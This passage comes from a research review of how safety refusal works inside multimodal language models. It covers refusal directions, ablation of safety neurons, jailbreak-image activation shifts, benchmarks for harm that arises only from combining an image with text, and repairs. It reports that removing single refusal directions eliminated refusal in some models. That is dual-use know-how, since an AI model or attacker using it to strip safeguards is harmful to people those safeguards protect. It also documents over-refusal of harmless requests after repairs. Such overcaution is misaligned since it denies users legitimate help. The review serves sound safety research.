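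| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
| 20 | −6 | −2 | −37 | −15 | −22 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

For images, the first direction alone reduces refusal by 30 points. The reduction grows to 53 points with 50 directions, but random directions account for nearly all of the growth. Li and colleagues point out that the net effect grows from 22 points with five directions to 28 with 50. However, it was already 25 points with one direction, so the measured effect on image refusal in this model is concentrated in a single direction.

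For text, the effect does level off after five directions, but it is too small to support much of a conclusion about text safety. Removing 100 directions lowered refusal by 7 points, whereas ablating 105 neurons spread over many layers lowered it by 72 points on VISAFE-EVAL. Reblitz-Richardson found text directions with much larger effects. Removing one refusal direction from each of three text models cut refusal of harmful requests from 57.5% to zero in OLMo, from 100% to zero in Qwen and from 90% to 47.5% in Llama. So text refusal may well depend on a handful of directions, but probably not the ones removed in the 100-direction test. Directions that best separate harmful from harmless text may represent recognition of harm more than refusal.

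Results from other models fit the original claim better. Going from five to 50 directions increased the effect on images from 7 to 42 points in Qwen3-VL-2B, from 4 to 19 in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 13 to 22 in Qwen3-VL-32B. Li and colleagues report no results for random directions in these models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the effect of random directions grew by 14 points over the same range, about as much as the increase in the 8B model and more than the increase in the 32B model. Only the 2B model's increase of 35 points is clearly larger. For text, GLM-4.1V-Thinking gives the best support, since five directions lower its refusal by 48 points and 50 lower it by 52.

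The formula could distort the results. It removes each component exactly once only if the directions are perpendicular, and this kind of decomposition does not generally produce perpendicular directions. Suppose two unit vectors, v₁ and v₂, have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and an activation of length 10 lies entirely along v₁. Removing both directions should leave nothing, but the formula subtracts 10v₁ and 8v₂, which leaves −8v₂, a vector of length 8 that points roughly opposite to the original activation. Li and colleagues do not say whether they first made the directions perpendicular. The random control would not reveal the problem, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

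### Is "diffuse" the right word?

Li and colleagues use "diffuse" to mean that visual safety is not concentrated in a few neurons, not that it is absent. They add that their results do not establish that all visual safety mechanisms are diffuse. A signal can be spread over many neurons and still lie along one direction. If a direction gives equal weight to 1,000 neurons, silencing one neuron removes only 0.1% of the signal, while removing the direction removes all of it.

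Qwen2.5-VL-7B does not fit even this description, because one neuron and one direction each had a large effect on refusal of images like those used in the search. The search did not find a neuron whose effect carried over to other images, but this could be due to the images as much as the model. Most of the harmful images were BeaverTails-V photographs and the harmless ones came from other collections, so the search favours neurons that respond to any difference between the two groups. Researchers could run the search separately on several image datasets and keep only the neurons that pass in all of them.

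The test of generalisation was probably also harder for images. Most harmful images used in the search were real photographs, while VISAFE-EVAL takes its harmful scenes from MM-SafetyBench or an image generator. The text neurons only had to generalise from one set of typed requests to another.

Removing 50 random directions lowered refusal of images by 25 points but refusal of text by only 3. The model may refuse many of these images by a narrow margin, so that almost any disturbance makes it answer instead. If so, an effect that grows as more directions are removed would partly reflect how fragile the refusals are rather than how many directions represent harm.

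Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the dimensions of visual safety from those of visual information in general. Pictures vary in many more ways than typed requests, and that alone may make the subspace separating harmful from harmless pictures larger. Li and colleagues also did not examine the encoder, the connector or how information moves between positions. Reading neurons only at the last position would miss a neuron that responds to a weapon at the image positions and is inactive afterwards.

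### Studies that report shared neurons

The three studies that report shared neurons start from how active a neuron is. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNexus*, searched Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VITA-1.5 for neurons that matter for text, images and audio. They scored each MLP neuron by the size of its average activation, multiplied by the length of the vector through which it writes to the residual stream:

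Sₙ = |āₙ| × ‖wₙ‖

In each layer, they took the top 3% of neurons for harmful inputs and removed any that were also in the top 3% for harmless inputs. They did this separately for text, text with an image, and text with audio, and called the neurons that appeared in all three sets "universal".

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule to requests in ten languages, with the harm mainly in either the image or the text. Within each language, image and text risks shared 70% to 80% of their safety neurons. *One Anchor for All*, by the same group, starts with the top 10% of neurons in each layer and keeps those that qualify for both image and text risks in English and in at least one other language. Both build on text-only work such as *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), which found a small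 set of neurons that regulates safety across languages.

All three studies then masked the neurons they had found and compared the result with that of masking random neurons from the same layers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that drew unsafe answers. For Shi and colleagues' first study, the masked neurons are all the safety neurons found by the search, including any not shared by both kinds of risk.

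| Study and model | Test | Nothing masked | Random neurons | Safety neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni | Omni-SafetyBench | 29.1 | 30.4 | 45.2 |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni | Lingua-SafetyBench | 29.7 | 30.7 | 52.1 |
| Yu and colleagues, VITA-1.5 | Omni-SafetyBench | 27.7 | 28.3 | 46.5 |
| Yu and colleagues, VITA-1.5 | Lingua-SafetyBench | 33.7 | 34.5 | 50.5 |
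| Shi and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | Harm in image | 30.7 | 26.1 | 51.2 |
| Shi and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | Harm in text | 19.6 | 20.7 | 58.4 |
| *One Anchor for All*, Qwen3-VL-8B | Harm in image | 30.7 | 28.3 | 50.4 |
| *One Anchor for All*, Qwen3-VL-8B | Harm in text | 19.6 | 20.3 | 51.0 |

These neurons matter for safety, since masking them raised the rate of unsafe answers by 16 to 39 points while scores on ordinary tasks barely changed. The Lingua-SafetyBench results for *SafeNexus* are especially useful because Yu and colleagues had found the neurons with a different benchmark. Li and colleagues' visual neurons failed when tested on a benchmark other than the one used to find them.

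The evidence that the neurons respond to harm in any modality is weaker. During the search, Yu and colleagues added a written instruction to every harmful input, but not to the harmless ones, telling the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. A neuron that responds to this instruction would therefore qualify for text, images and audio, even if it ignored the image and the audio. Shi and colleagues also used a written refusal prompt in their search, which could account for part of the 70% to 80% overlap.

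Yu and colleagues defend the instruction by arguing that jailbreak requests may not trigger a model's safety response without it, and that adding it to harmless inputs would trigger the response for those too. Both points are reasonable, but neither removes the confound. As a control, the harmless inputs could include an equally long instruction describing the request as safe and telling the model to answer.

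Some overlap would also occur without any safety content. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that text models and vision-language models share more than half of their most active units during multi-step reasoning. This is only a rough baseline, because they compared different models rather than different inputs to one model. Still, an overlap of 70% to 80% is less striking when compared with that figure than with the few per cent that two random selections would share.

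As evidence that the overlap is not specific to one benchmark, *One Anchor for All* reports that training only the shared neurons on English safety data also improved safety on other benchmarks. On FigStep, unsafe answers fell from 7.2% to 0.6%. But training the whole model lowered them to 0.8%, so this result is weak evidence about which neurons are shared. Training random neurons also works well. In Shi and colleagues' study, it lowered unsafe answers to image-based risks from 30.7% to 7.7%, compared with 6.2% for training the safety neurons. Masking gives better evidence, because masking random neurons had almost no effect.

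### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies count neurons differently. Li and colleagues confirm a neuron only if changing it alone affects refusal, while the other studies select neurons by activity and test them as a group. The top 3% of neurons in a backbone with 28 layers of 10,000 MLP neurons each would be 8,400 neurons before any subtraction, whereas Li and colleagues found only 48 to 130 for text. If 1,000 neurons each lower refusal by 0.03 points, masking them together could remove 30 points, although none would pass an individual test. Visual safety could therefore be diffuse in Li and colleagues' sense and still depend on a set of neurons that an activity score can identify.

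The inputs differ as well:

| Study | Harmful text | Harmful images |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Typed request without an image | Image with a fixed neutral instruction |
| Yu and colleagues | Typed request | Image with typed text |
| Shi and colleagues and *One Anchor for All* | Harmful text with a harmless image | Harmful image with harmless text |

In the last two studies, both conditions include an image and text, so a neuron can count as shared without responding to two different modalities. Only Li and colleagues compare text-only requests with images that always come with the same text.

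The studies also agree that refusal of text and refusal of images share some neurons. Li and colleagues found their text neurons without using any images, yet ablating them lowered refusal of harmful images in nine of ten models, so both kinds of refusal depend on them. The universal neurons in *SafeNexus* could largely belong to the same route from recognised harm to refusal, especially since a written instruction to refuse helped to select them.

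The studies still disagree about whether a compact set of neurons represents harm in the image itself. Li and colleagues did not find one that works across datasets, and the other studies did not isolate one from the text. Qwen3-VL-8B would be a good model for testing this because three of the four studies examined it. Researchers could repeat the activity-based search on it with harmful and harmless images, the neutral instruction and no added refusal prompt. They could then remove Li and colleagues' 92 text neurons from the resulting set and mask the rest on images from another dataset. If refusal of harmful images still fell sharply, the one-neuron-at-a-time search would have missed a visual contribution to refusal. If refusal barely changed, the shared neurons would mostly be the text neurons Li and colleagues had already found.

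## Testing harm that exists only in the combination of inputs

Combined harm arises when a text and an image or sound are each harmless alone but harmful together. For example, a user who is freezing might ask for the warmest place to put their hands right in. The question is harmless with a picture of a basin of warm water, but if the picture shows an open fire, a helpful answer could lead to a burn.

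Neither input reveals this harm on its own, so the model has to infer it from the two together. In a standard model, the encoder and connector process the image without the typed question. Their output for the image of the fire is the same whether the user asks about hands or firewood, so no probe on that output could tell the harmful pair from the harmless one. Information about the harm can first appear in the backbone layers where attention combines image and text.

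Three faults could lead to a dangerous answer. The model may fail to detect that the flames are exposed. It may detect this and interpret the question correctly, but fail to infer that the user would be burned. Or it may infer this and still give the dangerous answer, which is the recognition-refusal gap. Warnings must count as refusals in this test, because the best answer is probably to tell the user to hold their hands near the fire, not in it. A margin based only on the first word could count that answer as a failure.

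### The four-cell test

Researchers can check whether a model combines its inputs by comparing a pair in which both inputs are harmless with pairs that change only the image, only the text, or both. The table gives invented risk scores for two models.

| Image | Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm water | What does this show? | 1 | 1 |
| Open fire | What does this show? | 3 | 3 |
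| Warm water | Where can I put my hands? | 2 | 2 |
| Open fire | Where can I put my hands? | 4 | 9 |

The interaction is the part of the last score that the separate changes don't explain:

interaction = s(both) − s(image only) − s(text only) + s(neither)

The interaction is 4 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 0 for model A and 9 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 5 for model B. Model A adds 2 points for any fire and 1 for any mention of hands. With a cutoff of 3.5, it would flag only the dangerous pair among the four combinations, so it would pass a test that checked only its labels. But it would also flag a question about washing soot off one's hands paired with the same fire.

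Measuring refusal rates in percentage points can create a false interaction. Suppose a model refuses 1% of the pairs with neither change, 10% with either change alone, and 55% with both. The interaction seems to be 36 points (55 − 10 − 10 + 1). But each change alone multiplies the odds of refusal by 11, and both together multiply them by 11 × 11, from 1/99 to 55/45, so the interaction is zero on a log-odds scale.

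A stricter design uses each image and each text in one harmful pair and one harmless pair. For example, pictures of a dog and a toddler can each be paired with the questions "Can he have some chocolate?" and "Can I put flea drops on his neck?" Chocolate is dangerous for the dog, and flea drops are dangerous for the toddler. If a model only adds a score for the image to a score for the text, the scores of the two dangerous pairs sum to the same total as those of the two safe pairs. The model therefore can't rank both dangerous pairs above both safe ones, and rescaling the scores wouldn't change that.

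### Benchmarks for combined harm

The question about cold hands comes from SIUO, a benchmark introduced in *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024). It has 167 image-and-text pairs written by people and 102 written with a model's help, in nine areas such as self-harm, privacy and dangerous behaviour. Such pairs are hard to produce. GPT-4o generated 1,019 questions from 2,000 images, and only 102 passed the safety check and human review.

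The original study tested 15 models from 2023 and 2024 on the human-written pairs. GPT-4V did best, with 53% safe answers, and 13 models scored below 50%. The researchers also labelled each pair by whether it required integrating the inputs, applying knowledge or reasoning about consequences. These labels describe what a person would need to do, so a model that fails a "knowledge" item may still have the knowledge.

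*Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) reports newer SIUO results for two older open models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered safely 26.3% of the time and LLaVA-1.5-7B 13.2%. Fine-tuning on 1,400 generated examples, half of them with combined harm, raised these rates to 69.5% and 73.7%. Refusal of harmless requests from another benchmark rose from 0.2% to 7.0% and 6.3%.

SIUO cannot measure the interaction between image and text because all its pairs are harmful, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. The MSSBench benchmark includes chat questions that are each paired with a safe scene and an unsafe one. For example, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, and the picture is taken either from above a rail yard or on the track itself. Because both versions share the same text, the text alone cannot reveal the correct label, but the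 size of the image often does. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) found that calling every image with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe was right 82.3% of the time. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat this rule, with 88.4%.

On 88 pairs chosen so that image size gave no clue to the correct label, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 92.0% of the scenes correctly, Qwen3.8-Flash 84.1% and GPT-6.1 Sol 71.0%. The best of these models evidently handles most such cases, at least when asked to judge safety. But each MSSBench pair uses the same question with two pictures, so it covers only two of the four combinations of question and picture. A model could succeed by rating any view from a railway track as dangerous, whatever the user asked. To rule this out, researchers would need to add a question that is harmless with both pictures.

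Barrios and Barrios also compared how models rank scenes by risk with how they label them. Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe scene a higher risk score in 88.0% of the 600 MSSBench pairs, but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%. In the train pair, it gave the scene above the yard an 8.5% probability of being unsafe and the scene on the track 26.9%, so it labelled both safe. A lower cutoff for calling a scene unsafe would correct some of its errors.

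The ranking also had little effect on ordinary answers. Qwen3.5-2B ranked 92.0% of 150 pairs correctly when asked about safety. When it answered the users' questions, it warned of a risk in 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones. LFM2.5-VL-3B ranked 92.7% correctly and warned in about a quarter of each group. This resembles a recognition-refusal gap, but the safety instruction may have prompted an inference that the models don't make when they answer normally.

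### Perception or inference

Researchers can separate perception from inference by checking whether a model judges each input correctly by itself. For *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) collected separate human labels for the image, the text and the pair in 8,187 examples. Models labelled about 90% of the pairs correctly when all three were unsafe, but only 20% to 55% when only the combination was unsafe.

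In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had labelled both the image and the text correctly, so these errors look like failures to combine the two. In the other 66%, the model had also misjudged the image or the text, so a failure to combine them may not be the whole explanation. Even the 34% may not all be failures to combine, because a model can correctly label a photograph safe without noticing the detail that makes the pair dangerous.

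*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses another control, rewriting each image and question as a single sentence with the same intent. If a model warns a user who writes "I want to put my hands into this campfire" but not one who sends the picture, it can infer the danger from words, so the problem is probably in perceiving the fire or combining that information with the question. If it fails on the sentence too, better vision alone won't help. The 16 models generally did worse with images than with sentences, but their scores on the sentences were also far from perfect, so both faults seem to occur. As with the captions used for ShiftDC, rewriting may also make the danger more explicit.

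*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can explain how an image and a text produce harm together. Its benchmark, MuPHI, contains 659 harmful and 971 harmless pictures with captions printed on them. One shows banknotes coming out of a machine above the words "look like a million bucks", and the combination suggests counterfeiting. Harmless counterfactuals keep the picture but replace the caption.

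MuPHI also includes written rationales that explain the harm. A judge model compared these with the explanations that six open models gave for 96 of the examples. At least 87.5% of the explanations described the picture and the caption adequately, but only 52% to 76% identified why the combination was harmful, depending on the model and prompt. One model described the banknotes and the phrase correctly, then called the machine a "neutral device handling currency" and labelled the example harmless.

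Asking the open models to describe the picture and caption separately before judging them together raised their average macro-F1, which gives equal weight to harmful and harmless examples, by 17.5 points. This is further evidence that these models had extracted enough information from the inputs to score higher. GPT-5.5 already scored 81.1 without the extra step, which lowered its score to 77.7.

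The counterfactuals test this more directly. No model labelled both the harmful and the harmless version correctly in more than 35% of the 457 pairs. Saha and colleagues conclude that models fail to bind the two inputs together. But part of the failure may be due to a badly placed cutoff, since the open models often labelled harmless examples harmful. Like Qwen3.5-2B on MSSBench, they might have scored the harmful version higher than the harmless one in many more pairs than they labelled correctly, and a test that counts only changes of label would miss this.

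MuPHI's results may also not carry over to typed requests. The caption is part of the image, so the encoder could begin to combine the text with the rest of the picture before the backbone receives either. The task is also to label content rather than refuse a request. A model's written explanation may not match the computation behind its label.

More detailed reasoning chains could in principle show where an inference goes wrong. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Safe Unimodal Inputs Collide*, give the example of a user who asks for help cleaning a bathroom with two products that produce toxic gas when mixed. They argue that an error at one step spreads to later steps. But their benchmark scores each chain as a whole, so it does not show which step usually fails.

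### Comparing predictions with and without each input

FlowGuard, a detector from Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, compares what a model predicts from the text alone, the image alone and both together. For the image alone, it adds a neutral instruction such as "Describe this image". It records the probabilities of all possible first tokens in each run and computes four numbers:

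Uᵥ = KL(P_both ‖ P_text)

Uₜ = KL(P_both ‖ P_image)

R = 1 − JSD(P_text ‖ P_image)

S = (H(P_text) + H(P_image)) / 2 − H(P_both)

KL measures how poorly the second distribution predicts the first, so Uᵥ is large when adding the image changes the prediction a lot, and Uₜ is large when adding the text does. JSD is a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ, ranging from 0 to 1, so R is high when the text and the image lead to similar predictions. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty, and S shows whether the model is more certain with both inputs than with one.

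Suppose each input alone leaves the model evenly split between two possible first words, an entropy of 1 bit. With both inputs, the split becomes 90 to 10, an entropy of 0.47 bits, so S is 0.53. If each input alone gave a 90 to 10 split and both together gave an even split, S would be −0.53.

FlowGuard learns the usual range of these numbers from 10,000 ordinary questions about photographs and blocks inputs that fall outside it. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it cut the rate of harmful answers to unsafe VLSU requests from 36.8% to 3.1%. For three attacks that involve both the image and the text, it cut the rate from 84–94% to less than 9%. It wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs.

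S was the most useful of the four numbers for detecting attacks, with an AUROC above 0.88 alone. But it measures the model's certainty, so a model that overlooks the risk of a burn might begin "Put your hands..." with great confidence and produce a high S, as it would for an ordinary question. Some of FlowGuard's success may also come from recognising inputs unlike the short questions it learned from. FlowGuard does not simply react to alarming content, since it preserved most of the model's accuracy on harmless questions that look dangerous (79.5%, compared with 82.1% without it). A better control would keep each harmful pair's image and replace its text with a harmless instruction of the same form.

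The three runs are also not a full four-cell test, because they omit the case in which both inputs are harmless and remove an input where the test would replace it. Removing an image can itself affect refusals, since even a blank image changes how often some models refuse.

### What a test inside the model would need

Very few of these studies examine the model's internals. The benchmarks score answers, labels or explanations, and FlowGuard needs only output probabilities, so it also works on GPT-4.1-mini through OpenAI's API. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues came closer by swapping between matched safe and unsafe inputs, but they changed only one input at a time. Lee and colleagues found that directions can detect combined harm almost perfectly without controlling refusal.

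An internal test could apply the four-cell calculation to activations, at each layer and at both the question positions and the last position:

Δ = h(both) − h(image only) − h(text only) + h(neither)

Harmless combinations also create new meaning, so a large Δ would not by itself show that the model had inferred harm. For example, a fire and a question about toasting bread should also produce an interaction. Researchers would need a second set of four cells for harmless combinations and would have to check whether a probe can distinguish the two kinds of Δ on new topics.

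They would also need a separate probe for the fact the danger depends on, such as an exposed flame. If this probe fails at the question positions and the last position, the fact has probably not reached the place where the model could use it. If the probe succeeds but Δ contains no sign of harm, the model more likely failed to infer the harm. If both the fact and the harm are readable and the model still gives a dangerous answer, it may have a recognition-refusal gap.

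Researchers could test for such a gap by copying activations from a text run into the run with the picture, much like the test suggested earlier for speech. They would choose picture-text pairs that the model answers dangerously, but answers safely when a sentence describes the picture instead. They would then check whether the complete answers now include warnings. Copying activations from a sentence about a harmless pair should not have the same effect.

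## Using a repair to check the diagnosis

If researchers have located a fault correctly, repairing it there should make the model refuse harmful images or recordings again without changing how it treats harmless ones. The same repair should have less effect elsewhere in the model. MARS and the drift correction described earlier are tests of this kind, because both try to undo a modality shift.

### Why restored refusal is not enough

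Any change that makes a model refuse more in general lowers the rate of unsafe answers, whatever caused them. In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-Audio to break off harmful answers and refuse. Unsafe answers to harmful recordings fell from 56.7% to 0.3%, but the model then refused 85.5% of harmless questions.

Over-refusal can also show that a diagnosis is wrong. Take the earlier scale on which harmful text lies at +6, harmless text lies at −6, and the model refuses anything above 0. Suppose harmful images lie at −2. A researcher who thinks that attaching an image shifts every input by −8 would add 8 to every activation, which returns harmful images to +6. If the researcher is right, harmless images move from −14 to −6, and the model still answers them. If instead the model recognises harm less well in images,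 and harmless images were at −6 all along, the correction moves them to +2 and the model refuses them all. The correction restores refusal of harmful images in both cases, so the researcher has to test harmless images to tell which diagnosis is right.

A convincing test therefore needs several controls:

| Control | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| A random direction of the same length at the same site | Any disturbance of that size has the same effect |
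| The same correction at other sites | The chosen site is not special |
| Correcting every input, if the repair normally selects some | The selection contributes nothing |
| Harmless requests worded like harmful ones | The model has become more likely to refuse in general |
| Ordinary tasks | The repair has damaged the model |
| Harmful inputs from an unfamiliar source | The repair responds to one dataset's peculiarities |

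Testing a repair only on ordinary tasks can miss a rise in refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *SARSteer* tested Qwen2-Audio on pairs of recorded questions, such as one about faking a bank statement and one about obtaining an official statement. One defensive prompt raised refusal of the harmful recordings from 62.0% to 90.0%, but also raised refusal of the harmless ones from 21.6% to 63.6%. On AirBench, a general audio benchmark, the refusal rate rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%, and the average score fell from 7.43 to 7.31 out of 10.

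### Five corrections in five vision models

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* compares five corrections at an early, a middle and a late layer of five models. The prompts came from jailbreak benchmarks, and the researchers kept only those that a model had refused as plain text. Three corrections subtract a direction from the activations at one layer:

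- The image shift is the average change caused by attaching a harmless image.
- The text refusal direction is the difference between refused and answered text prompts.
- The attack residual is the average shift caused by jailbreak images minus the average shift caused by harmless ones.

The fourth correction is an instruction to ignore the image, and the fifth subtracts a random direction. For the image shift, the formula is

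h′ = h − ‖h_image − h_text‖ û

Here û is the average shift scaled to length 1, and the two activations inside the bars come from the same prompt with and without a harmless image. The researchers subtract the other directions at the same length, so only the direction differs.

The table gives the percentage of prompts refused after a correction at the latest layer tested. The instruction is the more emphatic of two versions.

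| Model | No correction | Image shift | Text direction | Attack residual | Instruction | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5 | 52.3 | 33.8 | 70.8 | 27.7 | 15.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 21.5 | 36.9 | 47.7 | 76.9 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.3 | 64.6 | 44.6 | 50.8 | 66.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 20.8 | 43.8 | 52.1 | 89.6 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Pixtral-12B | 21.3 | 74.5 | 68.1 | 53.2 | 76.6 | 23.4 |

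At this depth, all three directions raised refusal in every model, while random directions changed it by less than 5 points. The attack residual worked best in three models, and the instruction worked slightly better in the other two. Earlier layers gave less consistent results. At layer 10 of Pixtral, subtracting the attack residual lowered refusal from 26.2% to 16.9%. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the text direction had no effect.

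The instruction may do little in LLaVA-1.5-7B because it doesn't undo the effect of the image. At layer 16, the emphatic version increased the distance between activations and their text-only positions from 20.1 to 24.1.

In a separate test on prompts not used to compute the directions, the image shift beat a random direction in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the direction. But a random direction is a weak control, because in thousands of dimensions it barely overlaps with the few directions that affect refusal. Foo and Lee's directions between two sets of harmless prompts were a stricter control, and some of them changed the refusal margin considerably.

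### What the audit says about location

In all five models, subtracting the image shift worked better at later layers. In the separate test, it raised refusal by 6 to 29 points at the early layers and by 54 to 79 points at the late ones. The correction moves an activation towards its text-only version, and the model had refused all of these prompts as text. Near the end of the network, the correction therefore comes close to copying the text-only refusal into the answer. That could work wherever the fault began, so the better results at late layers don't show that the fault arises there.

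The researchers also tried to transfer the image shift between LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, whose activations have the same width. The two models' directions were almost at right angles, with cosine similarities of at most 0.04, and neither restored refusal in the other model. The researchers conclude that each model family needs its own calibration.

That is sound practical advice, but the result is weak evidence about whether the two models fail in different ways. Separately trained networks need not use the same coordinates for the same information, so two models could have the same fault and represent it along unrelated directions. To test this, researchers could learn a mapping between the two activation spaces from ordinary prompts, then use it to translate the direction before transferring it.

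The audit is also relevant to the earlier disagreement about whether images move inputs towards refusal or away from it. The image shift had a positive cosine similarity with the text direction in all 15 combinations, averaging 0.35. Subtracting the text direction generally increased refusal, so that direction must point from refusal towards answering, and the images apparently moved these prompts the same way. The paper puts the odds of 15 positive results by chance at about 1 in 33,000, but layers of the same model are not independent. Counting each model once gives odds of 1 in 32. The choice of prompts may also have contributed to the result. The models had refused all of them as text, so an image could only leave refusal unchanged or reduce it.

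### How far to trust the sizes

The size of the improvement depends heavily on how the researchers count refusals. Their main method looks for refusal phrases at the start of an answer. When a language model judged the answers instead, the refusal rate before correction was between 81% and 95%, compared with 11% to 32% by the phrase method. The average gain from subtracting the image shift shrank from 41 percentage points to 8. Subtracting the shift still beat the random direction in 13 of the 15 combinations, but if the judge is right, there was much less failure for the correction to repair.

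The strength of the correction also affects the refusal rate. In a test on 40 prompts at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model refused 32.5% of prompts at the standard strength and 72.5% at double that strength. These figures show no sign of the levelling off that the paper describes. The ranking of corrections compared at equal length might change if researchers tuned each one separately.

The corrections appear to do little harm to accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions. However, the image shift and the text direction give identical results in all 30 tests, 15 in each of two question sets. Two directions this different would be very unlikely to match in every test by chance, so the researchers may have applied the same direction twice. The accuracy results for at least one of them are therefore doubtful.

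The paper attributes the text direction to Liu and colleagues' method, CMRM, but CMRM is closer to the audit's image shift. The attack residual also differs from ShiftDC, which corrects each input using its own caption. The rankings therefore apply to the audit's directions, not to the published methods.

The audit shows that some directions restore refusal much better than random ones. But it includes no test on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so it can't distinguish a corrected shift from a general push towards refusal.

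### Whether the repair works best at the suspected layers

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) used causal mediation analysis to choose where to make their repair. This method disables parts of a model and measures how its answers change. Blocking layers 12 to 14 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, or layers 16 to 18 in LLaVA-OneVision, increased harmful answers the most. Within those LLaVA-OneVision layers, bypassing the MLP increased harmful answers more than making attention uniform did. Fu and colleagues describe this as locating neurons, but these interventions affect whole layers and modules.

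Their repair, CARE, works on the MLP activations in these layers. It first selects the image and text positions that seem most relevant to an attack. It then finds directions u along which activations from harmful inputs vary much more than activations from harmless ones:

C_harmful u = λ C_harmless u

Each C is a covariance matrix, and a larger λ means a larger ratio of harmful to harmless variation. CARE removes the top 256 directions and adds back part of an average harmless activation:

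h′ = Ph + β(I − P)h_harmless, where P = I − UUᵀ

The columns of U are the selected directions, which need not be perpendicular or have length 1, so the formula has the same potential flaw as Li and colleagues' removal of 50 directions. CARE computes separate corrections from image and text positions and combines them according to how much each changes the activation.

In Qwen2.5-VL, the rate of successful attacks fell from 20.0% to 6.6% on JailBreakV and from 36.3% to 8.7% on MM-SafetyBench. With random directions, the rates were 22.3% and 36.1%, so the choice of directions matters. The score on MM-Vet, a test of visual abilities, fell by about 6%.

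The choice of layers matters much less. Repairs in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL left an average attack success rate of 11.5%, compared with 12.1% for early layers and 13.8% for late ones. In LLaVA-OneVision, the rates were 21.7% for middle layers, 26.8% for early ones and 23.8% for late ones. Fu and colleagues take the lower rates in the middle layers as confirmation that they located the fault correctly. But if the fault were confined to those layers, repairs elsewhere should be much less effective.

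### Training images across a refusal boundary

Zhang and colleagues designed MMALIGNER to correct a shift by training. They compute a direction d̂ from harmless text to refused harmful text, then push 20 harmless image inputs along it until the model refuses. The median distance needed, τ, becomes the refusal boundary for images. An input's position relative to this boundary is

δ = (h − μ_harmless) · d̂ − τ

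where μ_harmless is the average activation for harmless image inputs. Harmful images mostly fell short of the boundary. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 91.6% of harmful text inputs lay beyond the boundary for text, but only 42.6% of the image versions lay beyond the one for images. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 31.9% and zero.

As a control, they pushed 50 other harmless image inputs by τ in different directions. The four models refused 68% to 92% of these inputs when the push was along d̂, and 0% to 18% when it was in the opposite direction or at right angles. High refusal along d̂ was partly expected, because τ is the distance at which about half of such inputs should be refused. The contrast with the other directions is more informative, because it shows that the text direction still controls refusal when there is an image, though not that a shift caused the original failures.

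MMALIGNER then fine-tunes the model with two aims. For harmful images, it minimises

a log(1 + e^(−δ)) + b max(0, δ)²

The first term pushes an image over the boundary, and the second stops it from going too far. For harmless images, the training penalises any change in their activations. Training on 200 pairs of examples raised the average refusal rate on MM-SafetyBench from 38.1% to 99.8%. The refusal rate was also near 100% on VLGuard, which was not used in training. Scores on the general benchmark MMBench fell by about 1%.

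The repair is impressive, but it doesn't clearly confirm the diagnosis. The training uses information about which images are harmful, so it could improve the model's ability to distinguish them instead of only correcting their positions. Training the connector alone on the same examples raised refusal to 70.8%. That doesn't show the connector was at fault either, because training one component can compensate for a problem in another.

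Zhang and colleagues also report that CMRM, ShiftDC and two other corrections lowered MMBench scores by 21% to 32%, whereas in the audit no direction lowered scores by more than a few points. The difference probably comes from how each group implemented the corrections, since both built their own versions of CMRM and ShiftDC, and Zou and colleagues had found little loss with the original ShiftDC.

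### Two repairs for audio

*SARSteer* takes its direction from text. For each harmful recording, the researchers add the sentence "I cannot assist with that" to the typed prompt and measure the average change in activations, v. They then remove the part of v that lies along the main directions in which harmless recordings vary:

v′ = v − UUᵀv

Adding v′ to Qwen2-Audio's activations lowered harmful answers on a spoken version of FigStep from 51.6% to 10.8%. The balanced refusal rate, which is the average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, rose from 70.2% to 80.0%. That average can hide over-refusal, because a model that refused every harmful request and 40% of harmless ones would also score 80%.

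They argue that directions computed from recordings cannot steer these models, because two such directions increased harmful answers. But one of the two points from harmful recordings to harmless ones, so adding it should make a harmful request look safer to the model. The other points from answered recordings to refused ones, so its failure is harder to explain. Foo and Lee increased the refusal margin in Qwen2.5-Omni with a direction computed from speech, so the limitation is not general.

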